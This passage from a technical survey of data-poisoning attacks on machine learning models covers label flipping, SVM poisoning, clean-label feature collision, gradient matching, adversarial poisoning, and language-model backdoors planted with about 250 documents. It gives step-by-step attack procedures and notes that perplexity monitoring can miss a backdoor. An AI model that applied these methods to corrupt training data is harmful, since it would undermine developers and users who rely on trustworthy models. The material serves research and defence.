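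The second column of results matters most for the relation between the two kinds of attack. The model misclassified ordinary adversarial examples, but they had almost no effect on its answers for other images. Su and colleagues found that such examples end up far from natural images in the network's internal representation, so what the model learns from them does not carry over. When they forced the confident kind of poison to match the internal statistics of clean images, TENT's error rate rose from 20% to 54%. The uncertain kind worked almost as well against TENT without this change. The model's predictions on it are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, so TENT, which minimises uncertainty, makes large harmful updates to the model.

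The result does not hold everywhere. On ImageNet-C, ordinary adversarial examples raised CoTTA's error rate from 63% to 69%. On CIFAR-100-C, they improved TENT, lowering its error rate from 60% to 42%.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes a newer, more selective attack, which aims to make the model err only on images that contain a trigger, such as a patch stuck to a physical object. The attacker knows the model's starting weights but not the adaptation method, and must get their own images into the same batch as the victim's. About 90% of the triggered images received the attacker's chosen label, while the overall mix of predicted classes, one of the few things an operator can monitor without correct labels, stayed close to normal. The effect resembles a backdoor, though the attacker never altered the original training data.

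### When more poison works less well

Every additional attack point helped the attacker against the running average, but more points may not always help when the operator retrains a classifier and a second model also checks incoming files. Malware changes over time, so some antivirus systems pair their classifier with a drift detector, which flags files unlike those in the training set. Analysts inspect and label the files that differ most, and the operator adds them to the next training set.

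In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), Yang, Lie and Papernot attacked a malware classifier paired with a drift detector. A malicious file counted as a success only if the classifier called it benign and the drift detector left it out of the 500 files it sent for inspection. The attacker knew a tenth of the training files and used them to compute a single change that could be added to any file without breaking it. For evasion, the attacker added this change to malware. For poisoning, the attacker added it to harmless programs, which analysts correctly labelled as harmless, hoping that the retrained models would associate the change with safe files.

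Against the detector CADE, the overall success rate could fall as the attacker added more poison. CADE compresses each file to a short list of numbers from which it must rebuild the original, and it flags files that land far from the centre of every class. As more poisoned files entered training, CADE had to distinguish them to rebuild them, but there was too little room to do so near the centre of the harmless class. It therefore learned to place files with the added change further out, where it would flag them. Very large changes similarly backfired in evasion attacks, because they were unlike anything in CADE's training data.

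Another detector, Transcendent, measures how far a file lies from a decision boundary. A file far on the benign side can look ordinary by that measure, so large changes designed against a plain classifier worked better against Transcendent than changes designed to reach the centre of the benign class. Yang and colleagues simplified the retraining by adding only the attacker's files to the original training set. A real operator would also add new, unpoisoned files, which might weaken the poison or make it harder to notice.

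### Poisoning as two nested problems

With a fixed training set, the attacker no longer watches the boundary move step by step. The operator trains once on everything, and the attacker has to predict the result. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, write the attacker's problem as

maximise L(V, w\*) over the poison P

where w\* minimises L(T ∪ P, w) over w

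Here T is the clean training set, L is the loss, w is the model's parameters, and V is a set of clean examples the attacker uses to measure damage. The second line is the inner problem, in which the operator trains on the clean data and the poison together. The first line is the outer problem, in which the attacker picks the poison whose resulting model does worst on V. In targeted poisoning, the attacker instead minimises the loss on one chosen input paired with a chosen wrong label.

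In evasion the parameters are fixed, so the attacker needs only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A poisoner needs to know how the trained parameters respond when a poisoned example changes, and the chain rule splits the calculation in two:

change in damage = (effect of parameters on damage) × (effect of poison on parameters)

The second factor is the hard one. At the end of training, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the parameters is zero, and it must still be zero after the attacker moves a poisoned point p slightly and the operator retrains. This condition gives

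dw\*/dp = −H⁻¹M

H, the curvature of the training loss, is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the parameters. M describes how the training gradient changes with p.

The running average is a simple case of this. The average of 100 points and one poisoned point p is the value of c that minimises the sum of the 101 squared distances. In one dimension, H is 2 × 101 = 202 and M is −2, so the formula gives 2/202 = 1/101. The average therefore moves 1/101 of a unit for each unit that p moves, which matches the first step of the detector that keeps all its data.

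### Flipping labels

The simplest poisoning attack changes only the labels of training examples. With the loss ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), an example pulls on its own score with a force of 1/(1 + eˢ), where s is positive if the model's classification matches the label. The input (2, 2) from the first worked example had a score of 4 and the label A, so it pulled with a force of 0.018. If the attacker changes its label to B, s becomes −4 and the force becomes 0.982 in the opposite direction. At the start of retraining, one flipped label therefore pulls as hard as about 55 correctly labelled copies of the same input.

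An attacker does the most damage by flipping the labels of the examples that the model classifies most confidently, rather than flipping labels at random. Finding the best combination is difficult because there are about 75 million ways to flip 5 labels out of 100, and strictly speaking, testing each one requires retraining the model. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes how Xiao and Eckert treated the choice of labels as an optimisation problem and devised an algorithm for attacking support vector machines.

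Random label flips give a baseline for the damage an attacker can do without any of this work. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, gave random wrong labels to some of 8,000 images, either MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST clothing, and trained three standard classifiers on the full set. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each classifier lost on clean test images.

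| Classifier and data | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| Linear support vector machine, digits | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Random forest, digits | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Logistic regression, clothing | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Linear support vector machine, clothing | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Random forest, clothing | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The two linear classifiers lost several points, while the random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, lost less than one. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so small reversals, such as the random forest doing best on clothing with the most poison, are probably noise.

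### Moving a single training point

An attacker who may also choose the input can do far more damage per example. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, solved the two-level problem for a classifier whose inner problem has a convenient structure. A linear support vector machine looks for small weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and it pays a penalty for each example that falls short. Its final weights are a weighted sum of the training examples:

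w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ

The label yᵢ is +1 or −1, and αᵢ measures the example's influence. After training, examples that score above 1 on the correct side have no influence (αᵢ = 0). Those that fall short of 1 have the maximum influence, a constant C that the developer chooses. Those that score exactly 1 have an influence between 0 and C.

When the poisoned point moves slightly, the examples in the last group must stay at a score of exactly 1. This gives a small set of linear equations, which the attack solves to find how every αᵢ and the constant term change.

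1. Copy a training example from the class under attack and flip its label.
2. Train the support vector machine with this poisoned point included.
3. Solve the equations to find the direction of movement that most increases the loss on a separate set of clean examples.
4. Move the point a short, fixed distance in that direction.
5. Update the trained solution and repeat until the loss stops rising.

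The steps must be short because the equations hold only while every example stays in its group. If the poisoned point moves to where the classifier scores its false label above 1, it loses all influence and the search stalls. With a linear boundary, the attacker must also limit how far the point can move, because a point on the wrong side adds C times its coordinates to the weights and can do more damage the further out it lies.

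Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images for each classifier. In their example runs, adding one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack started from an ordinary image with its label flipped, which did much less harm on its own, and then altered the image step by step. In a 7 labeled "1", the lower part gradually straightened to resemble a 1. In repeated runs, the error rate kept growing as more poisoned images were added, though it varied widely between random training sets.

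The attacker in this experiment knew the learning algorithm and all the training data. Biggio and colleagues call this assumption generally unrealistic, but suggest that a real attacker could collect a similar data set and use it to compute the poison. The training set was also so small that one image in 101 made up about 1% of the data, and the experiment does not show that one image would do comparable harm among 60,000.

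### Why deep networks make the inner problem hard

The support vector machine has a single best solution, which changes smoothly as the poison moves. This isn't guaranteed for a deep network, because its loss has many low points, and the random starting weights and the order of the examples help determine where training ends up. The attacker is therefore trying to predict the result of a training run that might come out differently if the operator repeated it.

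The formula for dw\*/dp also becomes unmanageable for large networks. For a network with 10 million parameters, H has 100 trillion entries, and it may have no inverse because the parameters can often change in some directions without affecting the loss. Optimising poisoned points one after another and retraining after each step, as in the 2012 attack, takes too much computation to be practical.

Attackers therefore approximate the victim's training. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced an attack that replaces full training with a few gradient steps and differentiates through those steps. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, credits this line of work with the first use of the two-level approach on neural networks. The quality of the approximation depends on how closely the few steps match the victim's full training.

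Another shortcut is for the attacker to maximize the same training loss that the operator minimizes, by picking poison that keeps the loss high even after the best possible training. This removes the awkward second factor from the chain rule. But the training loss includes the loss on the poison itself, so the attack may settle on examples that are hard to fit but do little harm to performance on clean test data. Attackers can also hold the network's parameters fixed and look for poison that would push the parameters in the desired direction during training. Some correctly labelled poisons work this way.

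Lu and colleagues kept the two separate objectives and used curvature to update the poison and the model together. They trained a second network to produce the poisoned images instead of adjusting each one, which let them generate tens of thousands at once. Their attack did more damage than earlier ones and ran at least ten times as fast. They found that the simplest attacks, including label flipping, often fail against deep networks.

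### How much poison an attack needs

Because the attacks have different aims, the amounts of poison they need are not directly comparable. The label-flipping and support vector machine experiments measured general accuracy, where all the honest data counteracts the poison. Hundreds of random flips lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by only a few points.

Khan and Abusaqer also ran a backdoor attack on the same classifiers. They stamped a small white square on some training images and labelled all of these as one class. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the classifiers assigned at least 96.7% of stamped test images to that class, and accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. Flipped labels had barely affected the random forest, but it assigned 99% to 100% of stamped test images to the chosen class.

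To poison a model that learns from the web, an attacker must first get altered data into its training set. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that this is practical. Some large image collections are distributed as lists of web addresses, and the owner of an address can change the image there after the list's compilers have checked it. The researchers calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two such collections by spending about $60 on expired domain names. This estimate covers only control of the images, not how a model trained on altered versions would behave.

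In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text suited to its size, and planted documents in the training data that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. Around 250 documents were enough to install the backdoor at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Over the range they tested, the attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training data.

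The contrast with the running average suggests why. Honest points pull the average back, so the attacker must supply a fixed share of the points. Clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it does little to counter what the model learns from the poisoned documents. The result covers a simple behaviour with a rare trigger, and may not extend to attacks on a model's general accuracy, which clean text constantly reinforces.

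Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied that general quality. They trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is roughly the number of words among which a model is undecided at each step, so lower is better. For a poisoned share ε, the relative increase was approximately

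Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

The exponent a was not a whole number, and both C and a changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

This is surprising because simple theories predict an exponent of 2. If a fraction ε of the points in an average lie at distance d from the rest, the average moves by εd, and the mean squared error on clean points rises by (εd)². More generally, a small amount of poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The loss on clean data is flat at its minimum, so a small move away from the minimum raises the loss in proportion to the square of the distance. Halder and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the loss varies smoothly enough and clean training ends at a well-defined minimum. A non-integer exponent means that one of those conditions fails.

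They propose that the cause is rare but informative examples. Suppose that training limits the influence of any example to some level τ. A low limit throws away information from the rare examples, which causes an error proportional to τ^(−β). A high limit lets the poison in and causes an error proportional to ετ^γ. (β and γ are positive numbers that depend on the data and the poison.) The two errors are of similar size when τ is about ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and since the damage grows with the square of the error, the exponent is

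a = 2β/(β + γ)

With β = γ = 1, the damage is proportional to ε. If the constants are the same, poisoning one per cent of the data would then do damage on the order of 0.01, compared with 0.0001 under the square law.

In a version of linear regression that can be solved exactly, the exponent also depends on how plentiful the data are. Suppose the chance of a value exceeding t is t^(−q), so that a higher q makes large values rarer. If the number of examples grows in step with the number of parameters, the exponent is q/(q + 2). If data are abundant before the poisoned share becomes small, it is 2 − 2/q. For q = 2 these exponents are 1/2 and 1, so removing 99% of the poison would reduce the damage by a factor of 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

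Simulations of the regression model agreed with both formulas. The connection to language models is looser: Halder and colleagues hypothesize that stopping training after a limited time has the same effect as the limit τ. They used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do because they wanted a measurable loss of quality. A few hundred documents with a rare trigger would probably leave perplexity on clean text almost unchanged, so a developer who monitored only that measure could miss a working backdoor.

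## Correctly labelled poisons aimed at a single input

A backdoor works only if the attacker can add the trigger to the input. An attacker who cannot alter the input must make the model misclassify it unaltered. An attacker who controls the labels could do this easily by adding a copy of the input to the training set under the wrong label, which a large enough network would learn to reproduce. But if someone else assigns the labels, the copy receives its true label and does no harm. The attacker then needs correctly labelled training images that have much the same effect as the mislabelled copy.

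*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) showed that such images exist. Koh and Liang took a network that told dogs from fish and retrained only its final layer. They chose alterations too small to see, using the kind of formula given earlier for how trained parameters respond when one training example moves. They attacked 591 test images one at a time. Altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to change the network's answer on 57% of them, and altering ten was enough on all but one.

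### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced a simpler and more effective method, feature collision. Suppose the target t is a photograph of a fish, and the attacker wants the network to call it a dog. The attacker takes an ordinary photograph of a dog, the base b, and looks for the image x that minimises

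‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the network's internal representation of x, the list of numbers that reaches the final layer. The term ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² is small when x and the fish have nearly the same representation. The term ‖x − b‖² is small when the pixels of x are close to those of the dog, so that a person will still label it "dog". The constant β weights the second term, so a larger β makes x look more like the dog but leaves its representation further from the fish's.

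The search runs as follows.

1. Start with x equal to the base image.
2. Compute the gradient of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² with respect to the pixels, and take a step of size λ in the opposite direction.
3. Pull every pixel part of the way back towards its original value, by replacing x with (x + λβb)/(1 + λβ).
4. Repeat until the two representations are close enough or the steps run out.

If λβ is 0.25 and the gradient step moves a pixel from 100 to 110, the pull brings it back to 108.

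The finished image is an adversarial example for the clean network, which would classify this dog as a fish. The attacker adds it to the training data, where it receives the label "dog". Retraining must now put this poison on the dog side of the boundary, and the target, a real fish, lies very close to it in feature space. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) states that the target takes the poison's label if it is closer to the poison in feature space than the poison is to the boundary after retraining. If the poison ends up 0.3 from the boundary and the fish is 0.1 from the poison, the fish must also be on the dog side.

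Evasion and feature collision both rely on a small, optimised change to the pixels that has a large effect inside the network. Koh and Liang's attack moved the altered images by less than 1% of the typical distance between a training image and the centre of its class in pixel space, but by about the full corresponding distance in feature space. Unlike an evasion attacker, who perturbs the input to be misclassified, a feature-collision attacker leaves that input unchanged and perturbs a different image. The attack has no effect until someone trains a model on the poisoned image.

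The attacker needs to know in advance what the target will look like. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) repeated one of the original feature-collision experiments with 50 poisons. The attack succeeded 92% of the time on the target image, but only 7% of the time on its mirror image. A poison aimed at one photograph of a car may therefore fail on another photograph of the same car.

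### Retraining only the final layer

Developers with little data often take a public pretrained network, freeze its earlier layers and retrain only the last one. This is the easiest case for the attacker, because f is public and stays fixed.

Shafahi and colleagues used the same dog-and-fish task as Koh and Liang, with 900 training images of each animal. They targeted each of 1,099 test images in turn, making one poison for it and retraining the final layer. Every attack succeeded, and the median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Test accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and never by more than 0.4. The attack worked equally well when they changed each pixel by at most 2/255.

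They also measured the angle between the final layer's weight vectors with and without the poison. The boundary had rotated by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data. As with the tilted boundaries described earlier, a rotation this large can barely change accuracy if it follows directions in which natural images vary very little. Koh and Liang observed that their attack moved the training image in such a direction.

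It also helped that the final layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training examples (1,801, including the poison). Requiring a particular score on each example gives 1,801 linear equations in 2,048 unknowns, which have a solution for any labels if the representations are linearly independent. Some boundary therefore puts the poison on the dog side, even though it sits among the fish, and still classifies every other training image correctly. With many more examples than weights, fitting the poison might mean getting other images wrong, and training could then leave the poison misclassified. Shafahi and colleagues warn that a 100% success rate is not generally possible for this reason, although they also reached it on 100 targets after adding cats as a third class.

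### Retraining every layer

A single poison failed when Shafahi and colleagues retrained the whole network. They were trying to make a small CIFAR-10 classifier label an airplane as a frog. Before retraining, the poisoned frog image and the airplane had almost the same representation because the poison exploited flaws in the earlier layers. Retraining on the poison with its correct label repaired those flaws, which moved its representation back among those of other frogs while the airplane's stayed among those of other airplanes.

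To stop the network from separating the two images, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target into each base before optimising it:

b ← 0.3t + 0.7b

The attack also used about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image. With 50 poisoned dogs, the network called a chosen bird a dog in about 60% of trials. With 50 poisoned frogs, the success rate was 53% for randomly chosen airplanes and 70% for the 50 airplanes the network had classified with the least confidence. The blended images are a much weaker example of "clean-label" poison than the dogs, because blending at 30% can change a pixel by up to 76 of the 255 brightness levels.

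On an example target, the attack failed without the blending, without the optimised collision, or when all 50 poisons were made from one base image. Many perturbed copies of one correctly labelled image mostly train the network to resist perturbations of that image, as adversarial training does.

The final boundary hardly moved in any of these runs, rotating by only a fraction of a degree even when the attack succeeded. Writing w for the final layer's weights and marking the values after retraining with a prime, the change in the target's score, apart from the constant, is

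w′·f′(t) − w·f(t) = (w′ − w)·f(t) + w′·(f′(t) − f(t))

The product (w′ − w)·f(t) comes from the change in the final layer, and w′·(f′(t) − f(t)) comes from the change in the target's representation, which is zero if the earlier layers are frozen. Under full retraining, the boundary in feature space stayed fixed, and changes in the earlier layers moved the bird's representation across it.

"Shifting the boundary" can therefore mean changing the representation. In both experiments the boundary moved in pixel space, since the same untouched photograph was on one side before training and on the other side afterwards. But the final layer of the fully retrained network was almost unchanged. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* notes that the poison's effect gradually wears off if the victim later retrains the network on new, clean data.

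### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also depends on knowing the victim's network. Two networks represent the same image by different lists of numbers, so a poison that coincides with the target in one may be far from it in the other. Zhu and colleagues proposed surrounding the target with several poisons p₁, …, pₖ, so that

f(t) = Σ cᵢ f(pᵢ)

where the weights cᵢ are at least zero and add up to 1. The score of a linear final layer at the target is then the same weighted average of its scores at the poisons. If three poisons with equal weights score −1, −2 and −3, the target scores −2. Any final layer that gives all the poisons the attacker's label must therefore give it to the target as well. Zhu and colleagues proved that the converse also holds: if the target lies outside the region that the poisons enclose, some linear classifier fits all the poisons but gives the target another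 label.

The poisons no longer have to be close to the target, so they show fewer visible traces of it. Zhu and colleagues optimised the poisons against several models at once, which let them succeed more than half the time against networks they had not used for crafting, with 1% of the training set poisoned. Their method stops once the target is inside the region, which often leaves it near the edge. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) instead pushes the target towards the centre, where it is less likely to fall outside the region when the network changes.

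### Gradient matching

All these methods are designed around one fixed representation, which a victim who trains a new network from scratch will not reproduce. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) targets the training steps instead. A mislabelled copy of the target produces a gradient that pushes the parameters towards the wrong answer. Correctly labelled images can have the same effect if their gradients point in the same direction.

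Let gₜ be the gradient, with respect to the parameters, of the loss on the target paired with the attacker's label. Let gₚ be the sum of the gradients that the poisons produce with their correct labels. A small training step of size α against gₚ changes the target's loss by about

−α gₜ·gₚ

If gₜ is (3, 4) and gₚ is (4, 3), their dot product is 24, and a step of 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.24. A training step meant only to fit the poisons therefore also moves the victim closer to the attacker's goal.

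Since the attacker does not know which parameters the victim's network will pass through, the attack uses one network already trained on clean data and minimises

1 − (gₜ·gₚ)/(‖gₜ‖ ‖gₚ‖)

This loss is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. Geiping and colleagues perturb images from the class they want the model to assign to the target, and use projection, as in PGD, to keep the change to each pixel within the budget. They take 250 steps from each of eight random starts and keep the best-aligned set of perturbations. The gradients are taken with respect to the parameters of every layer, whereas feature collision uses only the representation before the last layer.

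If the gradients of the training loss and the attacker's loss stay aligned throughout training, and the steps are small enough, ordinary training provably also converges to a stationary point of the attacker's loss. The attack optimises this alignment for only one set of parameters, so the proof has to assume that it persists. In a ResNet-18 trained on poisoned data, the measured alignment did stay positive throughout, while in a network trained on clean data it turned negative after the first phase.

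Gradient matching made newly trained ResNet-18 networks give the target the chosen wrong label in 90% of runs, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a budget of 16/255. Feature collision succeeded in 1.25% of runs in the same set-up. The attacker has to allow for how the victim trains. Random cropping and flipping of the training images cut the success rate from 100% to 32.5%, but it recovered to 91.25% when the attacker applied similar random changes while optimising the poisons. On ImageNet, altering 0.05% of the training images by at most 8/255 gave an 80% success rate over ten targets, and computing the poisons took less than four GPU hours. The attack was weaker against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on uploaded data. Even at 32/255, the attacker's label came first in only one of five runs, though it was among the top five in all of them.

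### How well the attacks hold up

Schwarzschild and colleagues found that reported success rates depended heavily on the experimental set-up. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% when they used a more common optimiser and routine cropping and flipping. Some supposedly clean poisons were also visibly distorted, including an image of a cat that had become unrecognisable. They then tested the attacks under the same rules on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training data poisoned and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

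| Attack | Final layer retrained, known network | Final layer retrained, unknown network | New network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.33% |
| Surrounding the target (Zhu and colleagues) | 33% | 7% | 0.67% |
| *Bullseye Polytope* | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

The method of Zhu and colleagues did far worse than in their own tests, which allowed changes of up to 25.5/255 and used several crafting models instead of one. The 26% for gradient matching is an average over three architectures. Geiping and colleagues reported 45% on ResNet-18 alone at the same budget, and *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) measured 75% in 20 trials. Any single success rate is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous these attacks are.

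People are unlikely to catch the subtler poisons by eye. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisons that altered images without changing their labels. Han and colleagues' defence compares each training image with a few that an expert has examined. Given 20 images confirmed as clean and two confirmed as poisoned, it found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisons planted by each of three attacks on CIFAR-10 (feature collision, *Bullseye Polytope* and gradient matching), and cut each attack's success rate to 5% or less. However, the defender must first find those two poisons, and four backdoor attacks still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time.

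### Easy and hard targets

Xu, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2026, first released in September 2025) that average success rates over random targets hide large differences between targets. They used gradient matching to attack 100 images of airplanes, trying each of the nine wrong labels on eight newly trained networks. The average success rate was 78.94%. But the attack succeeded every time for 58.67% of the combinations of image and label, and less than 40% of the time for 17.44% of them.

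To predict which targets are hard, they trained 100 networks on clean data and checked each test image after each of 40 passes. An image's score is the share of these 4,000 predictions that were correct. The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 airplanes with the highest scores and 93.83% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. With a frozen representation, feature collision succeeded 1.2% of the time on hard targets and 28.4% on easy ones.

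Poisoning may not explain all of that gap. Across all ten classes, the clean network already gave the attacker's label in about an eighth of the combinations, and these count as successes without any attack. Xu and colleagues removed them from a later analysis but apparently not from this comparison.

Even so, the score captures differences in vulnerability that confidence after training misses. In one test, two groups of airplanes had average final confidences of 99.85% and 99.99%, yet the attack succeeded on 47% of the first group and 91% of the second, which the networks had classified less consistently during training. Adding more poison did not remove the difference. Raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% increased success on the hardest targets only from 64% to 73%, while 0.1% was enough for 70% success on the easiest.

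The score separates the extremes better than it ranks ordinary images. Over 200 random airplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 500 training images each, the images with the lowest scores were actually harder to poison with gradient matching than those with the highest. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had too few examples per class for their predictions during training to be informative.

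The choice of wrong label also matters, since an airplane may be easier to turn into a bird than into a frog. Xu and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each wrong label from the clean network alone. They compute the gradient of the loss for the target paired with the wrong label, then find the smallest single gradient step in the parameters that produces that label. For the classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 and the input (2, 2), which scores 4, a step of size η towards label B lowers the score by about 8.84η, so the label changes when η reaches about 0.45. This step size resembles a margin, except that it measures a change in the parameters rather than the input. In eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the average step was larger for the hardest wrong label than for the easiest.

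## Adversarial examples used as poisoned training data

The targeted poisons described so far use a small number of altered images to change the classification of one input. An attacker who can alter the whole training set can instead make the trained network misclassify almost everything. Ordinary adversarial examples are enough, even when every image keeps its correct label. This follows from the shifted-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, as Nakkiran pointed out in 2019 in an addendum to his comment on their work.

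### Renaming the labels

Suppose a dataset has three classes, and PGD has perturbed every cat image towards "dog", every dog image towards "frog" and every frog image towards "cat". In the shifted-label experiment, each image also received the label of the class PGD had pushed it towards, and a new network trained on these images recognised many ordinary images of dogs.

Now rename the labels throughout the training set, so that "dog" becomes "cat", "frog" becomes "dog" and "cat" becomes "frog".

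| Training image | Pattern added by PGD | Label before renaming | Label after renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog | "dog" | "cat" |
| Dog | Frog | "frog" | "dog" |
| Frog | Cat | "cat" | "frog" |

After the renaming, every label is correct. The training algorithm treats a label only as a number, so the network still groups images in the same way but gives the groups different names. It now misclassifies every image it used to classify correctly. For example, it labels an ordinary dog "cat" instead of "dog".

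By the same reasoning, if the training images in the published CIFAR-10 experiment had carried their correct labels, the 43.7% of test images that the network classified correctly would instead have received the label of the preceding class in the list (bird for a cat, deer for a dog). The network would have been right about only 16.2% of test images. Nakkiran expected that attackers could force any other rearrangement of the labels in the same way.

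The attack depends on perturbations that contain information about the classes. Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations contained almost none, so by the same renaming, a network trained on correctly labeled images with these perturbations would still be 75.9% accurate.

### An ordinary attack on a fixed model

Earlier attempts to lower a deep network's general accuracy had tackled the two-level problem. In *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) trained one network to generate perturbations while it followed the training of an imaginary victim classifier. Their method cut the accuracy of a small CIFAR-10 network from 77.28% to 28.77%, but it took days of computation.

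Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, dropped the inner problem altogether. They trained a crafting model on clean data, fixed its parameters at θ\*, and chose the perturbations δᵢ that

maximise Σ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ\*), yᵢ)

Here F is the network, L the loss, and xᵢ and yᵢ are a training image and its correct label. Each perturbation must stay within the budget. This is the usual objective of an untargeted evasion attack, applied to the training set. A class-targeted version instead chooses the perturbations that

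minimise Σ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ\*), g(yᵢ))

The function g pairs each class with a different class, as in the example with cats, dogs and frogs. The method, which Fowl and colleagues called adversarial poisoning, has four steps.

1. Train the crafting model on clean images.
2. Run 250 steps of PGD on every training image, using one of the two objectives.
3. Store each perturbed image with its original label.
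4. Let the victim train a new network, of any architecture, on the stored images.

The number of steps used to make adversarial examples seems to affect whether they work as poison. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) point out in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* that examples made with only 20 steps had failed in earlier work.

The table gives the accuracy of newly trained ResNet-18 networks on clean test images.

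| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 90.52% | not reported |
| Untargeted poison, 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
| Untargeted poison, 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Class-targeted poison, 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| Class-targeted poison, 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |

The untargeted poison at 8/255 reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below the 10% expected from guessing. It reduced the accuracy of four other architectures to between 6% and 11%. Random noise of the same size did little harm.

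On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the class-targeted version, which gives every class its own pattern, was far more effective. Fowl and colleagues found that untargeted attacks pushed images into fairly few classes. If hens and ducks both acquire ostrich patterns, a network cannot use those patterns to tell hens from ducks, so it still has to learn from the visible content.

Recent reruns on CIFAR-10 found a somewhat weaker effect. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured 11.21% accuracy after adversarial poisoning, and Liu and colleagues measured 19.11% with the class-targeted version.

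Several checks support Nakkiran's explanation. The poisoned ResNet-18 correctly classified 99.99% of its training images, but only 6.16% of the same images without the perturbations. Its mistakes also followed the attacker's pairing of classes. If the attacker had pushed dogs towards "cat", the network classified clean cats as dogs. When Fowl and colleagues replaced the correct labels with those the crafting model assigned to the perturbed images, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

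That rise might have come only from the crafting model's knowledge, passed on through the new labels as in Wallace's distillation experiments. To test this, Fowl and colleagues had the crafting model label photographs of house numbers with CIFAR-10 classes and trained a network on them. The network did not reach comparable accuracy, so the perturbed images themselves must have contributed. Relabelling is not a practical defence because the victim would need the crafting model, and training one requires clean data.

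### Making the loss small instead of large

Also in 2021, Hanxun Huang and colleagues introduced "unlearnable examples", which rely on the opposite objective. Their perturbations make the training loss as small as possible. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, write the problem as

minimise Σ L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over both θ and δ

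The attacker trains a stand-in model on the perturbed images for a few steps, uses PGD to adjust the perturbations so that its loss falls further, and repeats. (Many researchers now use "unlearnable examples" for any perturbation meant to make data useless for training, including adversarial poisoning. The original type is called error-minimising noise.)

The perturbations were meant to make the loss on each image so small that the model would learn almost nothing from it. With the loss ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the image's score, the gradient with respect to s has a magnitude of 0.5 when the score is 0. If a perturbation raises the score to 6, the magnitude drops to about 0.0025, and the image has almost no further influence on training.

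However, the loss is small only for the stand-in model. The victim starts from random weights, so the perturbation does not lower its loss at first. During training, the victim learns the perturbation, which is easier to learn than the visible content. Once the victim has learned it, the loss is close to zero and training nearly stops. This fits the finding in *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) that effective perturbations of this kind changed a new network's parameters very little.

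Maximising and minimising the loss can have similar results because both attach a faint pattern to each label. In adversarial poisoning the pattern belongs to another real class, while in error-minimising noise it may mean nothing outside the perturbed training set. In 2021 tests by Fowl and colleagues, adversarial poisoning reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 6.25%, compared with 19.85% for error-minimising noise.

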